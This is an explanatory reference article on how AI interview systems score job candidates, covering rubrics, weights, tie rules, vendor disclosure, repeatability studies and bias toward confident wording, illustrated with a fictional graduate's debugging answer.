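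The judge needed its earlier probability estimates. A version that recalculated the probabilities from scratch after every answer passed only 2% of the tests in which an irrelevant exchange should have left them almost unchanged. A version that started from its previous estimates passed 98% of those tests, as well as every test in which the applicant boasted without adding evidence.

The judge writes a reason for each change, which makes the assessment easier to check. In one example, an applicant's resume listed a fraud-detection model as deployed, but the applicant explained in the interview that a compliance restructuring had prevented its deployment. The judge moved a little probability from high to medium. Its written reason was that the correction removed one piece of evidence but didn't count against the applicant's ability.

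The researchers tested the system on 180 simulated applicants, each played by a language model with one of six preset skill profiles. The judge's belief changed by an average of 0.062 after the first answer and 0.021 after the twelfth, so the judge was settling on an assessment. By the end, its belief pointed to the correct profile 76.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% from the resume alone. The resume result equals chance because the researchers paired every resume with all six profiles, so it doesn't show how informative real resumes are. They describe the simulation as a coarse indicator of the system's behavior, and real applicants are likely to be vaguer, more varied and sometimes dishonest.

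This system gives the hiring team the transcript and the record of the judge's changes, but no composite score or ranking. The team decides how much each competency matters.

### One answer, from transcript to rank

The AI interviewer asked the fictional graduate from the start of this reference how they had ruled out other causes of the crash. The graduate replied:

"It could have been the memory, the cache or the graphics driver. It wasn't the memory, because the logs showed plenty free. Then we noticed that every laptop that crashed had the same old driver. We updated it and the crashes stopped."

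This employer uses prompted scoring. The instructions tell the language model to rate problem solving from 1 to 5 according to a rubric and quote its evidence. For a 3, the candidate must suggest a cause and test it. For a 4, they must suggest several possible causes and explain how they ruled out at least one. For a 5, they must explain how they ruled out every cause except the real one.

The reply is 42 words long, so a 10% transcription error rate would mean about four wrong words. Suppose one of them is "wasn't", transcribed as "was". The graduate now appears to blame the memory because plenty of it was free, and then to blame the driver. The AI evaluator might detect the error from context, or it might give a 3 because the graduate seems confused and doesn't seem to have ruled anything out. A coding test has no transcription step because it runs exactly what the candidate typed.

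**Interpretation.** With a correct transcript, the AI evaluator gives a 4. The graduate named three causes and ruled out the memory, but never came back to the cache. A more generous reader could give a 5, since the crashes stopped after the driver update, which makes the cache an unlikely cause. A stricter one might ask who the graduate meant by "we" and whether it was a colleague who noticed the driver. The rubric doesn't settle either point. Once someone has set the required output for a test case, its result isn't open to such arguments.

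The AI interviewer could have asked a follow-up question about the cache, but it moved on to the next topic. The graduate had turned the cache off on one customer's laptop and seen it crash again, and would have earned a score of 5 for saying so.

**Aggregation.** The graduate also gets a 3 for communication. The employer averages the two levels and multiplies by 20, which gives a composite of 70 out of 100. Twenty candidates have 80 or more, and another 30 have exactly 70, so the graduate is tied for places 21 to 50. With two competencies and five levels, only nine composites are possible, so a large group is bound to have ties. The software lists tied candidates in the order they finished the interview, and the graduate, who finished early, appears 22nd.

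The graduate could have received a different score with the same skill. If the AI interviewer had asked about the cache, the graduate would have scored 80 and joined the leading group. If "wasn't" had become "was" and the AI evaluator had given a 3, the composite would have been 60 and the graduate would have ranked below 50th.

The score also depends on the weights. The table compares the graduate with two other candidates, first with equal weights and then with problem solving counting for 70% of the score.

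| Candidate | Problem solving | Communication | Composite, equal weights | Composite, 70% problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The graduate | 4 | 3 | 70 | 74 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Candidate C | 5 | 2 | 70 | 82 |

Candidate B ranks first with equal weights and last when problem solving counts for more. Point values also affect the result of a coding test, but there the points depend on whether something happened. In an AI interview, the employer is weighting levels that were already a matter of judgment.

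### Do these systems analyze faces and voices?

HireVue, the best-known vendor, used algorithms to link applicants' facial expressions in video interviews to their traits and qualities, but says it no longer analyzes faces. About a year before the company announced the end of the practice, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint argued that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

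HireVue announced the change on January 12, 2021, but Maurer (2021) reported that it had stopped using the feature in March 2020. The company said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value to the assessments." EPIC noted that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. The day it announced the change, HireVue (2021) published the results of an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

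HireVue says its AI-scored video assessments now use only the transcript and ignore facial expressions, body language, appearance, background and tone of voice. Avery and colleagues report the same about the system they studied. SHRM has reported that other vendors also dropped facial recognition and vocal intonation analysis, and now look only at the candidate's choice of words.

Even when an AI interviewer scores only the words of an answer, the score can depend on phrasing as well as substance. Talent Select AI, one of the vendors in SHRM's report, uses the specific words in a transcript to measure personality, motivation and some professional competencies. A candidate might explain well how they fixed a bug and still lose points for their phrasing.

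A vendor's statement about one product may not apply to another. HireVue launched a voice-based AI interviewer in June (HireVue, 2026). HireVue says that none of its products analyze facial expressions or emotions, but the new one can include an English proficiency score based partly on fluency and pronunciation. For that score, an outside company, Speechace, receives the candidate's audio and transcript. A candidate for a job that requires spoken English may therefore be scored on how they sound, even though HireVue's other AI-scored interviews don't score this.

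An AI interviewer can check for cheating separately from scoring the answers. micro1's report includes a proctoring score, but Aka and colleagues don't explain what the software monitors to produce it. A promise that face and voice don't affect the competency scores may not cover a proctoring score.

Accent can also affect a score indirectly, because a transcription service may make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. HireVue tested several transcription services and found that Rev.ai had average error rates between 7% and 10% for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for the others. HireVue also compared native and non-native English speakers and reports that Rev.ai made fewer errors than the alternatives, but it doesn't give the error rate for non-native speakers.

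## Are the grading criteria written down, and who can see them?

The criteria behind an interview score have five parts: the competencies, a description of each score level (the rubric), the weights, the cut score and the rule for ordering tied candidates. An employer can write some of these down and leave others out. In the fictional graduate's case, the employer had two competencies, a rubric and equal weights, but it had no cut score and nobody there had thought about ties. The software listed tied candidates by finishing time, earliest first, which put the graduate 22nd. Listing the latest first would have put the graduate 49th.

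The table shows which layers are usually written down and who can usually read them. Much of this information comes from vendors' documents. Zhao and Wei accept such documents as evidence of what a company discloses about a product's design, but not as independent evidence that the product works.

| Layer | Automated coding test | Trained scoring model | Prompted scoring | Human screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
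| Competencies | Written. Vendor, employer and often candidate | Written. Vendor, employer and sometimes candidate | Written in the instructions. Vendor, usually employer, sometimes candidate | Often only the job ad |
| Score levels | Exact required outputs. Vendor and employer see them all, candidate sees samples | Written scales for human raters. Vendor and employer | Written if the instructions describe each level. Vendor, employer or both | Often unwritten |
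| Weights | Points per test case. Vendor and employer | Competency weights: vendor and employer. Weights inside the model: nobody can read them as criteria | A formula, which may be secret, or nothing in writing | Usually unwritten |
| Cut score | Written. Employer | Written, if there is one. Employer or vendor | Often just the number of interview places |
| Tie rule | Rarely stated | Rarely stated | Rarely stated | Rarely stated |

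A coding test is scored by an exact rule that an employer could publish in full. A trained scoring model also applies a fixed rule, but nobody can read it as a list of criteria. When a language model is prompted with scoring instructions, anyone who has the instructions can read the criteria, but the model may not follow them. Human screening often has no written rubric.

### Automated coding tests

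Coding tests have exact grading criteria, but candidates can see only part of them. According to HackerRank's *Test Cases in Coding and Approximate Solution Questions* (2025), candidates normally see what their program printed for a hidden test case and whether it passed, but not the input or the required output, so when they fail one, they aren't told what it was checking.

Vendors can publish exact rules even for qualities that sound subjective. *Coding Report Format* explains that HireRoo bases its readability score on cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through a program. The software compares the candidate's figure with those of several model answers and gives a lower score for more paths. Anyone can check the calculation, but a program with few paths can still be hard to read.

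Descriptions of what a score means are less exact. According to the score guide in CodeSignal's *General Coding Assessment* (2024), someone who solves the first three questions has good problem-solving skills. Someone who solves the fourth instead of the third scores only about four points higher, but the guide describes this person as someone who "can develop complex applications." CodeSignal infers that ability from which questions the person solved in a 70-minute test.

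Employers control most of the weights. In an example from HackerRank's *Scoring Certified Assessments*, a candidate gets 45 of 50 points in a general coding section and 50 of 75 in a database section. The recruiter weights the sections at 40% and 60%, so the candidate's total is 76%. With the weights reversed, it would be 81%.

Employers also choose the cut score. On the testing platform Coderbyte, the default is 70%, and Coderbyte's *Qualifying scores for Assessments* says that changing it does not affect the messages candidates receive. A written cut score may also need a date to show which candidates it applies to. In an example from HackerRank's *What happens to Candidate statuses if the cutoff score is altered?* (2025), an employer raises its cut score from 50 to 70 partway through hiring. A candidate who already scored 60 stays qualified, but one who scores 60 the next day fails.

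Written rules for breaking ties between candidates are hard to find. HackerRank's *Modify Evaluation Settings for Tests* (2025) says that candidates above the cut score "will be marked as qualified in a random order", but doesn't explain whether a recruiter who has time for only ten of them will see the same ten at the top of the list.

### Trained scoring models

HireVue has a written rating scale for each of its 19 competencies and, according to its guide for employers, gives the scales to customers. The company's public explainability statement includes the scale for communication, which covers seven behaviors and gives examples for three of the five levels. On organization, a novice's message is "disorganized", an intermediate's is "reasonably organized" and an expert's is "well organized". Recruiters use scales like this to rate candidates who opt out of AI scoring, but two careful recruiters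 could disagree about whether a message is "reasonably" or "well" organized.

The scoring model applies fitted weights, not the scale. HireVue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* describes the company's algorithms as "static and deterministic", meaning that they don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. HireVue could therefore publish the exact rule, but reading the weights wouldn't show a candidate how to give a better answer, because each answer becomes 768 numbers with no individual meaning.

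HireVue mostly explains scores by referring to the rating scale. In its 2025 statement, the company calls this "essentially a task of describing the Competency being measured" and the level the candidate reached. A candidate rated intermediate in communication can therefore learn what intermediate means, but not which part of their answer kept them from a higher level.

The employer's settings determine how much the candidate sees. HireVue recommends turning on a candidate feedback report and an "evaluation transparency screen", and turning off numeric scores. Its guide for employers says that every assessed candidate gets a feedback report, but the 2025 statement lists the report as optional and includes a template email inviting candidates to ask for one.

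Candidates also may not know which of their answers the AI evaluator scores. The business columnist Gene Marks reports that HireVue's models score only answers to questions that HireVue developed, so answers to an employer's own questions don't count toward the AI score.

### Prompted scoring

With prompted scoring, the employer often writes the criteria. TestGorilla's *Defining scoring criteria for custom AI interviews* tells employers to define a good answer to each question, which the AI evaluator uses to score answers from 0 to 5. HackerRank's AI interviewer, Chakra, lets employers set up the competencies and rubric in a chat, according to its launch post on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. The vendor may still set some of the weights. At the assessment company Canditech, employers can write their own rubric, but if several AI evaluators score the same answer, the system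 gives them equal weight.

Written instructions can be vague. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of how language models react to hesitant phrasing in interview answers, includes its full scoring prompt. Whether an answer gets a 5, 4, 3 or 2 depends partly on whether it has all, many, some or few good examples. A 3 also describes someone who needs a supervisor's guidance with new skills, which a single interview answer will rarely show. Some prompts don't describe the levels at all. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) includes one that tells a language model to check an interview evaluation and score it out of 10, without explaining what separates a 5 from an 8. The researchers used it to compare interview systems, not to select candidates.

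Even clear criteria don't fully determine the score, because the language model also relies on what it learned in training. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared workers' ratings with those of different models on the same responses, counting a rating of 7 or more as acceptable. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. One model accepted 3.0%, and another, which gave almost everything the same score, accepted 97.9%. These weren't job interviews, but the result suggests that a cut score of 7 means little unless the employer also specifies the model, because switching models could change who passes even if the criteria stayed the same.

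A language model may also apply weights that nobody wrote down. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimated how much each feature of a freelancer's profile counted with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by comparing the model's scores for profiles with every combination of a set of features. Skills, experience and reputation on the freelancing platform had strong, consistent weights. The paper also measured how the weights varied with the job, such as between remote and on-site contracts. An employer may have to run a similar experiment to learn a model's real weights, since reading the prompt won't reveal them.

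Sometimes outsiders can't read the prompt either, as with micro1's proprietary system. Aka and colleagues do give the requirements for passing in one of their experiments, in which candidates applied to be junior web developers. Candidates had to be rated at least Mid-level on all three technical skills and on soft skills, score at least 70% on the proctoring check and have two years of relevant experience. But outsiders can't read the instructions that the AI evaluator used to decide who was Mid-level.

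About 6,400 people completed that interview and 287 passed, but the next round had only 35 places. Recruiters saw who had passed and chose the shortlist themselves, so the published cut score was only part of what determined who got a place.

Commercial secrecy isn't technically necessary. Stuart and colleagues released their research system's code, along with their tests and simulated interviews.

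Instructions about ties can change candidates' scores. In *You're Hired* (2026), a language model interviewed ten other AI models and gave them all 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then had it compare the transcripts side by side and told it that it "MUST differentiate" between candidates whose answers differed in quality. That solves the problem of ties, but if an employer did the same with people, a candidate's score would depend on the other candidates in the batch as well as on the rubric.

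### Human recruiters

The criteria in human screening are often less explicit than those in any of these systems. Aka and colleagues describe the platform's conventional process as having "no fixed decision rule or scoring rubric." Recruiters who worked without AI interviews had to fill 35 places using resumes and an automated resume score. More than 35 candidates had a perfect score, so recruiters had to choose among them with no written rule.

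Interviews can also be graded without written criteria. Lorna Erickson, who co-founded an interviewer training firm, told SHRM that working without any rating system is among the worst errors an interviewer can make. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, provides an interview guide with rating criteria and a rating scale for every question, so that people who review recorded answers have written criteria to apply.

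According to HackerRank's *Scorecard Assist* (2026), human interviewers often find scorecards tedious, and recruiting staff have to chase interviewers to complete them. To address this, the company offers an AI feature that drafts the scorecard from the transcript, the candidate's code, the test results and the interviewer's notes. A rejected candidate who obtains the written reasons for a human interviewer's decision could therefore be reading text that software drafted.

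### Do the written reasons explain the score?

Many AI evaluators write a reason for each score, but that reason may not be what produced the score, even if it quotes the transcript correctly and fits the rubric. TestGorilla makes a stronger claim, telling employers that its AI provides reasoning "explaining exactly why a candidate received their score."

Sometimes one model produces the score and another writes the explanation, so the explanation can't be what produced the score. At HireVue, employers can use Interview Insights to add explanations, which Claude writes from the transcript, to the trained scoring models' scores. Claude might correctly point to a good example of teamwork, but it had no part in the weighted sum that produced the score. HireVue also has a method that deletes phrases and measures how much the score changes, which is better evidence of which phrases affected the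 score.

In prompted scoring, one language model can write both the score and the reason for it. The model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece can depend on the ones before it, so a reason written after the score can't have influenced it. Even when the reason comes first and can influence the score, the score may not follow from it.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely language models' overall verdicts followed their own ratings on a rubric. The models compared AI-written answers to difficult chatbot questions. They rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, giving a brief justification for each, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for the weights that best fitted this equation:

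overall verdict = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅ + error

Each f is the model's rating on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and b is a starting value. If the verdicts followed consistently from the ratings, the error would be small.

For most of the models, the ratings left much of the variation in verdicts unexplained, including 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for one version of DeepSeek-R1-32B. Letting the criteria interact, so that style could count for more in a correct answer, explained little more. Ratings on most of the criteria also rose and fell together, with correlations often above 0.93. If the same thing happened in interviews, separate ratings for problem solving and communication might mostly record a single overall impression.

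These figures probably overstate the problem. The models were told to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand, so the weights could reasonably differ between questions. The equation counts those differences as error. The models are also old, and none was scoring interviews. But the study shows that a model can write out ratings and then reach a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

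Employers can avoid part of this problem by having the language model rate only each competency and using ordinary software to combine the ratings with fixed weights. The total then follows exactly from the ratings, as it did for the graduate, but each rating is still the language model's judgment. To test the reason given for a rating, someone could delete the evidence it cites and score the answer again. The graduate got a 4 for explaining how they ruled out the memory. If the AI evaluator repeatedly gave a 4 without that sentence, the stated reason would be wrong.

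Written reasons are useful even if they don't show how the model reached its score. Unlike a score alone, they let a recruiter check whether the quotation is accurate and whether the rubric supports the level, and change the score if either check fails.

### Should employers keep the criteria secret?

The main arguments for keeping the criteria secret are leaks and coaching. Leaks are a familiar problem in coding tests, and HackerRank's *April 2026 Release Notes* (2026) refer users to instructions for managing leaked questions. In interviews, a candidate who knows that a score of 5 requires ruling out every cause but one can invent a debugging story that meets it, or ask a chatbot to write one. Vendors also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because a competitor could copy a prompt in seconds. A competitor that copied the method behind a trained scoring model would still need thousands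 of rated interviews.

HireVue has made a different argument, that publication wouldn't help anyone. Maurer reported in 2021 that Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, said its algorithms could be made public but that there were thousands of customized models, which weren't interchangeable. Tarafdar, Rets and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend that AI companies go beyond opening the "black box" and be transparent about how they design and develop their software, among other things. Lindsey Zuloaga and Nathan Mondragon, two of the paper's four authors, have worked for HireVue. Their advice makes sense for 768 unreadable numbers, but it doesn't justify withholding a readable rating scale or prompt.

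The risk of leaks is a good reason to protect questions and hidden test cases, but a weaker reason to hide the grading criteria. CodeSignal, for example, publishes its specifications but keeps changing the questions. Goldman Sachs's advice about efficient solutions prompts applicants to write better programs without giving away answers.

Coaching is a more serious objection for interviews, but keeping the criteria secret also makes scores less accurate. The graduate missed a 5 by leaving out the cache test, not knowing that the rubric rewarded ruling out every cause. When candidates can't see the criteria, the score partly measures how well they guess what the employer wants. People who have paid for coaching or know someone at the company will guess better.

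HireVue's description of its technology also weakens the case for secrecy. The company says its models are harder to game with particular words or phrases because they respond to meaning. If so, publishing the other 18 rating scales would do little to help candidates who only recite keywords. Publishing would be riskier for the vendor that Avery and colleagues studied, since its model gives credit for individual words such as "team". Neither approach can detect a well-told invention, but an interviewer has a better chance of exposing one by asking for details.

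Knowing the weights, cut scores and tie rules would give a coach little help in preparing candidates. A candidate who knew that ties went to whoever finished first might rush the interview, but the employer could prevent that by choosing a better tie rule.

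## Are the criteria applied the same way to every candidate?

Written criteria protect candidates only if the AI evaluator applies them to everyone in the same way. Automated coding tests and trained scoring models give highly repeatable scores, but a language model prompted to score answers can give the same answer a different score on a second try. Even a perfectly repeatable AI evaluator can score two equally good candidates differently if their phrasing affects the result or if the transcription software makes more mistakes with one of them.

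### Scoring one answer many times

In March 2026, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues had nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate answers to ten common interview questions, such as how the candidate handled a conflict with a teammate (*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, 2026). The questions and answers came from a popular interview guide on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They told each model that it was interviewing candidates for a mid-level or senior software engineering job at Google, Meta or Amazon, and asked it to write about 200 words of feedback and then choose one of five ratings, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". They repeated each request 10 to 50 times and collected 4,600 ratings.

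Of the ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", 14.0% were "Leaning No Hire", 8.4% were "Hire", and less than half a percent were "Strong Hire". No model chose "No Hire". If 400 applicants got ratings in these proportions, about 309 would share the same rating, and the employer would need a tie rule to rank them.

Real applicants' ratings would probably vary more. The guide offers all ten answers as good examples, so a careful human interviewer might also have rated them similarly. Because the experiment included no bad answers, it can't show whether the models would have recognized one.

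In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write both good and bad applications for three entry-level jobs, at five levels of quality. They then asked a separate copy of the model to rate each application from 1 to 5, without telling it the intended level. The model rarely gave a 1, even to the worst applications, which mostly got a 2 or a 3. But each step up in quality raised the rating by about 0.7 points, so the model could tell better applications from worse ones. The ratings were bunched toward the top of the scale. Managers rate employees in a similar way, hardly ever using the lowest two of five levels in the company data that Rilke and Sliwka review.

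Rating five applications at once spread the scores out and reduced the average error from about 0.75 points to 0.51, but each score may then depend on the other four applications.

### What the repeatability figures mean

Zhu and colleagues report a reliability coefficient for each model, ranging from 0.16 to 0.85. In simplified form, the coefficient is:

reliability = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between repeats)

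The coefficient is 1 if a model gives an answer the same rating every time and rates some answers higher than others. It can be low either because the ratings change a lot from one repeat to the next or because they barely differ between answers.

| Model | Reliability coefficient | Answers that got the same rating on every repeat (worst and best runs) | Spread of ratings between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
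| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 80% in both | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 20% in both | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.34 | 60% and 80% | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 10% and 50% | 0.26 |

Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating of most answers, while GPT-5.4 mini usually gave the same rating again. Gemini's coefficient is still more than twice as high, because its ratings differed much more from question to question. The third column is useful to a candidate who wants to know whether a second try would bring the same rating. The coefficient is more useful to an employer that wants a ranking, since even small random changes can reorder candidates with close scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on both measures.

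Individual scores can also change between runs when the coefficient is high. In a 2026 study, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, a DeepSeek model reached a coefficient of 0.992, but that figure describes scores averaged over several runs. Only 72% of the individual scores were identical from one run to another.

Agreement among the nine models in the audit was also low, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers who classify text usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

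The audit's data don't support another of its findings, that the same answer can get ratings two levels apart depending on the type of question. Zhu and colleagues compare an answer to "Tell me about yourself", which most models rated "Leaning No Hire", with an answer to a question about not knowing something, which Gemini 3 Flash nearly always rated "Hire". But the two answers were different, so the second may have been better. The comparison also mixes different models. A proper test would pair one answer with several questions that it fits equally well.

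The audit also didn't collect human ratings of the ten answers, so it's unclear whether the models were too harsh when they rated most of them below "Hire". The prompt named the five ratings without a rubric describing what an answer needed for each one, and an employer that supplies descriptions may get steadier scores. Newer models have since superseded all nine, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. The differences between the models are a better guide, because they show that an employer can't assume its own AI evaluator is repeatable without testing it.

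### Do AI evaluators agree with experts?

Other researchers gave language models detailed rubrics and compared the models' scores with those of trained people. The results were much better, at least for the strongest models.

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, used interviews with teachers and other school staff in Tennessee who hoped to become principals. One question was how they would hire effective teachers. Human scorers rated four aspects of each person's reasoning, such as their use of evidence, and recorded which of six priorities the person mentioned. Six language models then scored 93 of the answers with the same rubric. The table shows how closely the models agreed with the human scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges cover three sets of instructions, from a bare rubric to one with worked examples.

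| Who agreed with whom | Reasoning | Hiring priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Human scorers with each other | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 with the human average | 0.80–0.87 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the human average | 0.76–0.85 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Amazon Nova Lite with the human average | 0.44–0.60 | 0.55–0.59 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human average about as well as the human scorers agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models because Rubin and Grissom had each model score every answer ten times, then compared the average with the average human score. Both averages are steadier than individual scores, so a product that scores each answer once would do somewhat worse.

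Examples of scored answers helped most of the models. GPT-4o's agreement on reasoning rose from 0.64 with the rubric alone to 0.81 with examples and explanations of their scores.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) compares language models' scores with experts' scores for real applicants to university healthcare programs. In a multiple mini interview, candidates respond to a series of short scenarios, such as consoling a grieving friend. Experts had rated 1,001 responses from 1 to 7 on several criteria. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, had an agreement of 0.62 with the experts, on a measure that penalizes large differences more than small ones. GPT-5 reached 0.43, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had designed the instructions around Llama models.

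The paper describes the best result as comparable to human experts, but its figures for agreement between people (0.62 for one set and 0.53 for another) come from school essays, not these interviews. The experts had also watched the candidates on video, while the models read only a transcript.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. On the question about the grieving friend, an earlier Llama model's agreement was 0.22 when the researchers gave it only the criteria. Adding a weak, a middling and a strong example raised this to 0.36, and cleaning up the transcript and scoring each criterion separately raised it to 0.53. Using four or more examples made the scoring worse, and the model's scores moved toward the score of the last example. An employer could therefore change candidates' scores by reordering the examples in its prompt, without changing the rubric.

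Trained scoring models have a longer record. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig and colleagues (2023) brought together six studies from hiring systems in use and concluded that machine learning could score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges. HireVue hosts the paper on its website.

Human judges are inconsistent too, so matching them is a modest standard. Avery and colleagues found that agreement between human raters was only 0.66 and that their ratings drifted with the time of day. Rilke and Sliwka compared human and AI ratings more directly, using an earlier experiment in which people typed out text from hard-to-read images. Human supervisors saw one page of each worker's results and rated the worker from 0 to 100. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, supervisors gave about ten points more for the same results.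 GPT-5-mini, with the same information, gave no extra points. The page of results and the bonus rule together explained 27% of the variation in the human ratings and 99% in the model's.

Unlike that task, an interview answer usually doesn't give the models a number to use, and their judgment there looks more like people's. They can also have trouble telling criteria apart. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* found that a language model's scores for personality traits were comparable to human ratings but distinguished poorly between traits.

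### Why identical requests can get different scores

In prompted scoring, the AI evaluator usually sends the transcript to a language model on another company's servers. The model writes its reply one piece at a time, calculating how likely each possible next piece is. A setting called temperature determines how often it picks something other than the most likely piece. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely one, so identical requests should get identical replies.

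Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, or the lowest value a model allowed, and the ratings still varied. They don't explain why, but one common cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions.

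A difference that small almost never matters, but when two continuations are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterward builds on that choice. In the graduate's case, one run might begin its feedback with the careful check on the memory and end with a 5, while another might begin with the cache the graduate stopped mentioning and end with a 3. The audit's models wrote about 200 words before each rating, so there were many points at which this could happen.

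If the AI evaluator scores each candidate only once, the recruiter sees one number, and nobody at the employer can tell whether a second run would have given a different one.

One remedy for inconsistent scores is to score each answer several times and average the results. Rubin and Grissom ran each model 50 times on a trial set and found that about ten runs were enough for a stable average. Asking the models to rate their confidence is less effective. They reported confidence between 0.6 and 1 for 87% of the interview scores, so the ratings did little to identify the doubtful ones.

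### What a model update does to scores

Scoring the same answers repeatedly doesn't protect candidates from a change of model. In the audit, GPT-5.4 mini rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 Pro rated them "Leaning No Hire" every time.

Suppose the cut score is "Leaning Hire" and a vendor switches from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4 Pro halfway through a hiring campaign. A candidate who gave one of these answers before the switch advances, but one who gives the same answer afterward doesn't. On average, the audit's most expensive models gave ratings about 0.3 points lower than the cheapest ones, so an employer that pays for a better model may unknowingly raise its standards.

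If a new model only scored answers more harshly, the employer could lower the cut score and the ranking would stay the same. But models can also rank the answers differently. The rankings from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.94, while those from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro had a correlation of 0.31. The second figure is unreliable because it is based on ten answers that GPT-5.4 rated almost identically, so small differences in score can reorder them.

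Providers often offer dated versions of their models, so the same version can score every candidate in a hiring campaign. If the model is switched partway through, everyone can be scored again with the new one. A trained scoring model stays the same until the vendor retrains it, which changes the weights for everybody.

### How inconsistency changes a ranking

A small scoring error can matter a great deal when candidates have similar scores. The following example is an illustration and is not based on measurements of any product.

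Two candidates have true scores of 3.5 and 3.2. A candidate's true score is the average they would get if the AI evaluator scored the same interview many times. All applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is roughly how far a typical applicant is from the average. Each candidate's actual score is their true score plus a random error, and the two candidates' errors are unrelated.

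If r is the reliability, the typical error in one score is 0.5 × √(1 − r). Comparing two candidates involves two errors, so the typical error in the gap between them is larger by a factor of √2. The chance that the weaker candidate comes out ahead is then:

Φ(−0.3 ÷ (0.5 × √(2 × (1 − r))))

Φ is the function that gives probabilities for a bell curve. The table applies the formula to the audit's coefficients for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 Pro, with Avery and colleagues' figure for human raters between them.

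| Reliability | Typical error in one score | Typical error in the gap | Chance that the weaker candidate ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.57 | About 30% |
| 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.41 | About 23% |
| 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.27 | About 14% |

In the first row, the weaker candidate comes out ahead in 30% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Scoring both candidates ten times and averaging would reduce the 30% to about 5%, provided that the errors in the ten runs are unrelated.

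Many decisions involve much smaller gaps. When 400 people apply for ten jobs, the candidates ranked 10th and 11th may be almost level. If their true scores differ by 0.1, the weaker candidate will score higher about 36% of the time, even at a reliability of 0.85.

It therefore makes more sense to read a close ranking as a set of broad groups. *MÖVE* (2026), a German project that ranks AI models for use in government, had a language model repeat its judgments ten times and found that the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. It recommends treating the results as tiers. HireVue gives employers similar advice about candidates, though a candidate just below the edge of a tier has the same problem as one just below a cut score.

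Averaging and tiers deal only with random errors. If an AI evaluator marks down a certain way of speaking, it will do so in all ten runs, and the average will be just as unfair as a single score.

### Does confident wording earn a higher score?

The graduate told the AI interviewer, "It wasn't the memory, because the logs showed plenty free." Another candidate might say, "I think it probably wasn't the memory, because the logs seemed to show plenty free." Both gave the same reason, but the second candidate hedged.

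*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* tested this difference with 100 interview questions, each with a confident answer and a hedged version of it. The researchers used GPT-4o to add the hedges and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. Seven language models then scored sets of ten answers on a five-point rubric. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, which is about 20% lower. (The paper gives the difference as 25.6%, which is close to what results from dividing the gap by the lower score.)

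The models' assessments also included conclusions about ability. The researchers read the final assessments from 11 confident and 11 hedged interviews with one model, Llama 70B. These described 7 of the confident candidates as having at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of the hedging candidates. They included praise for the clarity of 8 confident candidates and none of the hedging ones. Attempts to correct the bias reduced the gap for some models and left it unchanged or widened it for others.

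The researchers suggest that hedging could lead to sex discrimination, because women hedge more than men in interviews. The difference they cite is small, at 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, or less than half a hedge in a 250-word answer. The experiment compared heavily hedged answers with unhedged ones, so its 20% gap is weak evidence of how much lower women would score on average. The gap matters more to candidates of either sex who hedge a lot. The models tested were fairly small, and stronger ones may score hedged answers differently.

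Candidates sometimes hedge because they are unsure. Someone who says the logs "seemed to show" free memory may be less sure of the evidence than someone who says they "showed" it, and a good interviewer would ask how sure the candidate is.

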